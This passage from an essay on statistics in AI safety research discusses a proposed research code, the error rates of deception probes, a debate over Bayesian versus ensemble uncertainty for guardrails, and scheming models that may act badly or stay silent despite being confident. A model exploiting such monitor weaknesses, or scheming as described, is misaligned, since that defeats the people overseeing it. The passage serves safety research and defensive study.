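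Both samples are too small to describe the field. One person classified the pilot papers, and finding no replications in ten papers is compatible with a true share of up to 28%. In the audit, a second person checked only three of the eight papers, and only one of the eight was about mechanistic interpretability. Navaie also states that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers. The published averages contradict this: papers on learning from human feedback averaged 0.75, and those on interpretability and robustness scored 1. The evidence is more consistent for uncertainty than for verification.

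The code could also produce paperwork without better research. Navaie acknowledges that well-funded organisations could fill in convincing but empty records, and proposes random checks and a lottery that selects claims for independent testing. A more basic weakness is that a long list of possible failures may be inaccurate. The code requires calibration tests only where applicable, and researchers could often argue that the tests don't apply. A stronger rule would require researchers to give probabilities for specific outcomes and publish how many of those outcomes occurred.

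Adoption is another problem, because the only company following the code would have to pay for documentation and hostile testing while its competitors move faster. Navaie suggests that conferences require compliance for acceptance, that regulators and large customers ask for it, and that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. This reserved money would also support the kind of applied statistical work that Rodriguez said struggles to get funding. Nobody has yet tested whether the code improves research. Navaie proposes a trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory adopts it for some projects and compares them with projects that don't use it.

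### Whether specialisation is more efficient

Joint work takes time away from what each researcher does best. Dan Nettleton told the statisticians' panel that doctoral students are unlikely to get more years of training, so what every statistician must know may have to shrink for the field to cover more. He compared the field to a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees and outperforms a single tree because the trees differ. Su similarly expects statistical research on language models to become a "mosaic" of specialised methods with no single underlying theory.

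The random forest analogy also supports joint work, because a forest needs a rule for combining its trees. Specialists who work separately still have to combine their results, and errors can enter when one team hands its work to another. Suppose interpretability researchers report that a deception probe is 95% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of honest and deceptive replies. The probe might flag 1% of honest replies and miss 9% of deceptive ones, or it might flag 9% and miss 1%. Across a million honest replies, the first probe would raise 10,000 false alarms and the second 90,000. A safety team that knows only the accuracy cannot tell which to expect.

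The interpretability team could prevent this mistake by reporting both error rates and describing the test data, which doesn't require anyone to master all three fields. So specialisation is a reasonable argument against training everyone in everything, and perhaps against founding a new discipline, but a much weaker one against sharing reporting formats or adding a statistician to a safety team.

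### Bayesian estimates on unfamiliar inputs

Critics also question whether the most ambitious joint proposals would work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes that developers prove an AI system safe relative to a mathematical model of the world. Commenters in a forum discussion of that proposal argued over whether the Bayesian part of Bengio's related plan adds anything.

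A sceptic pointed out that a Bayesian model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any data. If the prior is the one implicit in ordinary neural networks, the results should resemble an ensemble's. If someone finds a better prior, developers could build it into ordinary training.

A defender replied that ordinary networks often settle on one pattern and ignore others that fit the data just as well. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect coins, and it learned to move right instead. The defender added that ensembles do little to fix this in practice. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, likewise argues that a safe system must account for its uncertainty about which explanation of the data is correct.

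Each side is partly right, as a calculation shows. Suppose the coin was always on the right during training, so "go right" and "get the coin" both fit the data perfectly, and suppose the prior favours "go right" by 99 to 1 because it is simpler. Bayes' rule leaves those odds unchanged however long training lasts, so even a perfect Bayesian agent would be 99% confident in the wrong rule.

It would still give the right rule a probability of 1%. If five separately trained networks each had a 1% chance of learning to get the coin, the chance that at least one did would be only about 5%. The other 95% of the time, all five would agree on the wrong rule. This matters for a guardrail like Scientist AI, which has to act on small probabilities of serious harm.

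The defender suggested that an ensemble might need to be extremely large to match a Bayesian model, and that Bayesian methods could make it easier to reason about very unlikely events. Bayesian methods might also allow stronger mathematical guarantees or priors that people can read and change. The sceptic thought that only readable priors would be useful, and that developers could get the same benefit from an ensemble of readable models.

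Existing Bayesian approximations might also lose the 1%. According to Papamarkou and colleagues, the ones that need less compute describe only the area around a single solution, whereas the members of an ensemble can reach several solutions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo explores more widely, but they do not say whether its advantage over ensembles holds on unfamiliar inputs.

Bengio answers in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that neural networks can come closer and closer to the true Bayesian probabilities with more computation, even without more data. That would solve the approximation problem but not the problem of a bad prior. In the example, the exact answer is still 99% confidence in "go right". The simulations Bengio and his colleagues have reported also used toy problems, whose probabilities a computer can calculate exactly.

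The sceptic therefore seems right about current methods, although accurate Bayesian probabilities would add something, as the defender argues. Neither position is an argument against other ways of quantifying uncertainty.

### Deceptive models

The same sceptic had a deeper objection, that the most dangerous model may not be uncertain. It may interpret an unfamiliar situation correctly and still act badly, or detect that something is wrong and not report it. Like the Bayesian researchers' similar doubts about deception, this objection counts against relying on the model's own uncertainty, but developers still need error rates for the tools that monitor the model.

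Disagreement between several models might also help if some of them are honest. The sceptic accepted that developers would have good options if, say, 25% of the models in an ensemble were not scheming (secretly pursuing their own goals). If each of five models independently had a 25% chance of being honest, at least one would be honest 76% of the time. But models trained in the same way may all turn out alike, and the sceptic saw no reason to expect Bayesian methods to produce honest models more often than ordinary training does.

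The defender replied that a system that only predicts the world has less reason to scheme than one trained to achieve goals. But developers would need some additional property, such as interpretability, to guarantee that it isn't scheming. The objection is therefore a reason to combine uncertainty estimates with interpretability instead of using the estimates alone.

### False authority

Error bars can make a weak result look scientific. Xing warned the statisticians' panel that terms such as "uncertainty quantification" and "causality" can create an "illusion of understanding" and lead researchers to stop before examining how a model works on real problems. Bo and colleagues describe a similar danger they call "human-washing", in which researchers use human participants superficially to make their work look valid.

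An interval can create false confidence because it covers only some sources of error. Gao's probe for planted instructions, for example, raised more than twice as many false alarms on new tasks as its calibration bound allowed. A manager who saw only the bound would have trusted the probe too much. Uninformative certainty scores also swayed people in the experiment by Warren and colleagues.

Leaving out error bars can mislead people too. Zhang complains that public rankings of language models usually give each model a single score with no margin of error. Suppose one model gets 91% on a test of 1,000 questions and another gets 90%. Readers would see the first model ranked higher, but if the models' errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

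Developers can reduce both problems by stating what an interval covers. With a label such as "sampling error only, English conversations from March", the manager would know that the bound might fail in another language or on new tasks. The developer could then publish how often later results fell inside the stated bounds. If far fewer than 95% of results fell inside intervals labelled 95%, users would know to distrust the developer's next interval.
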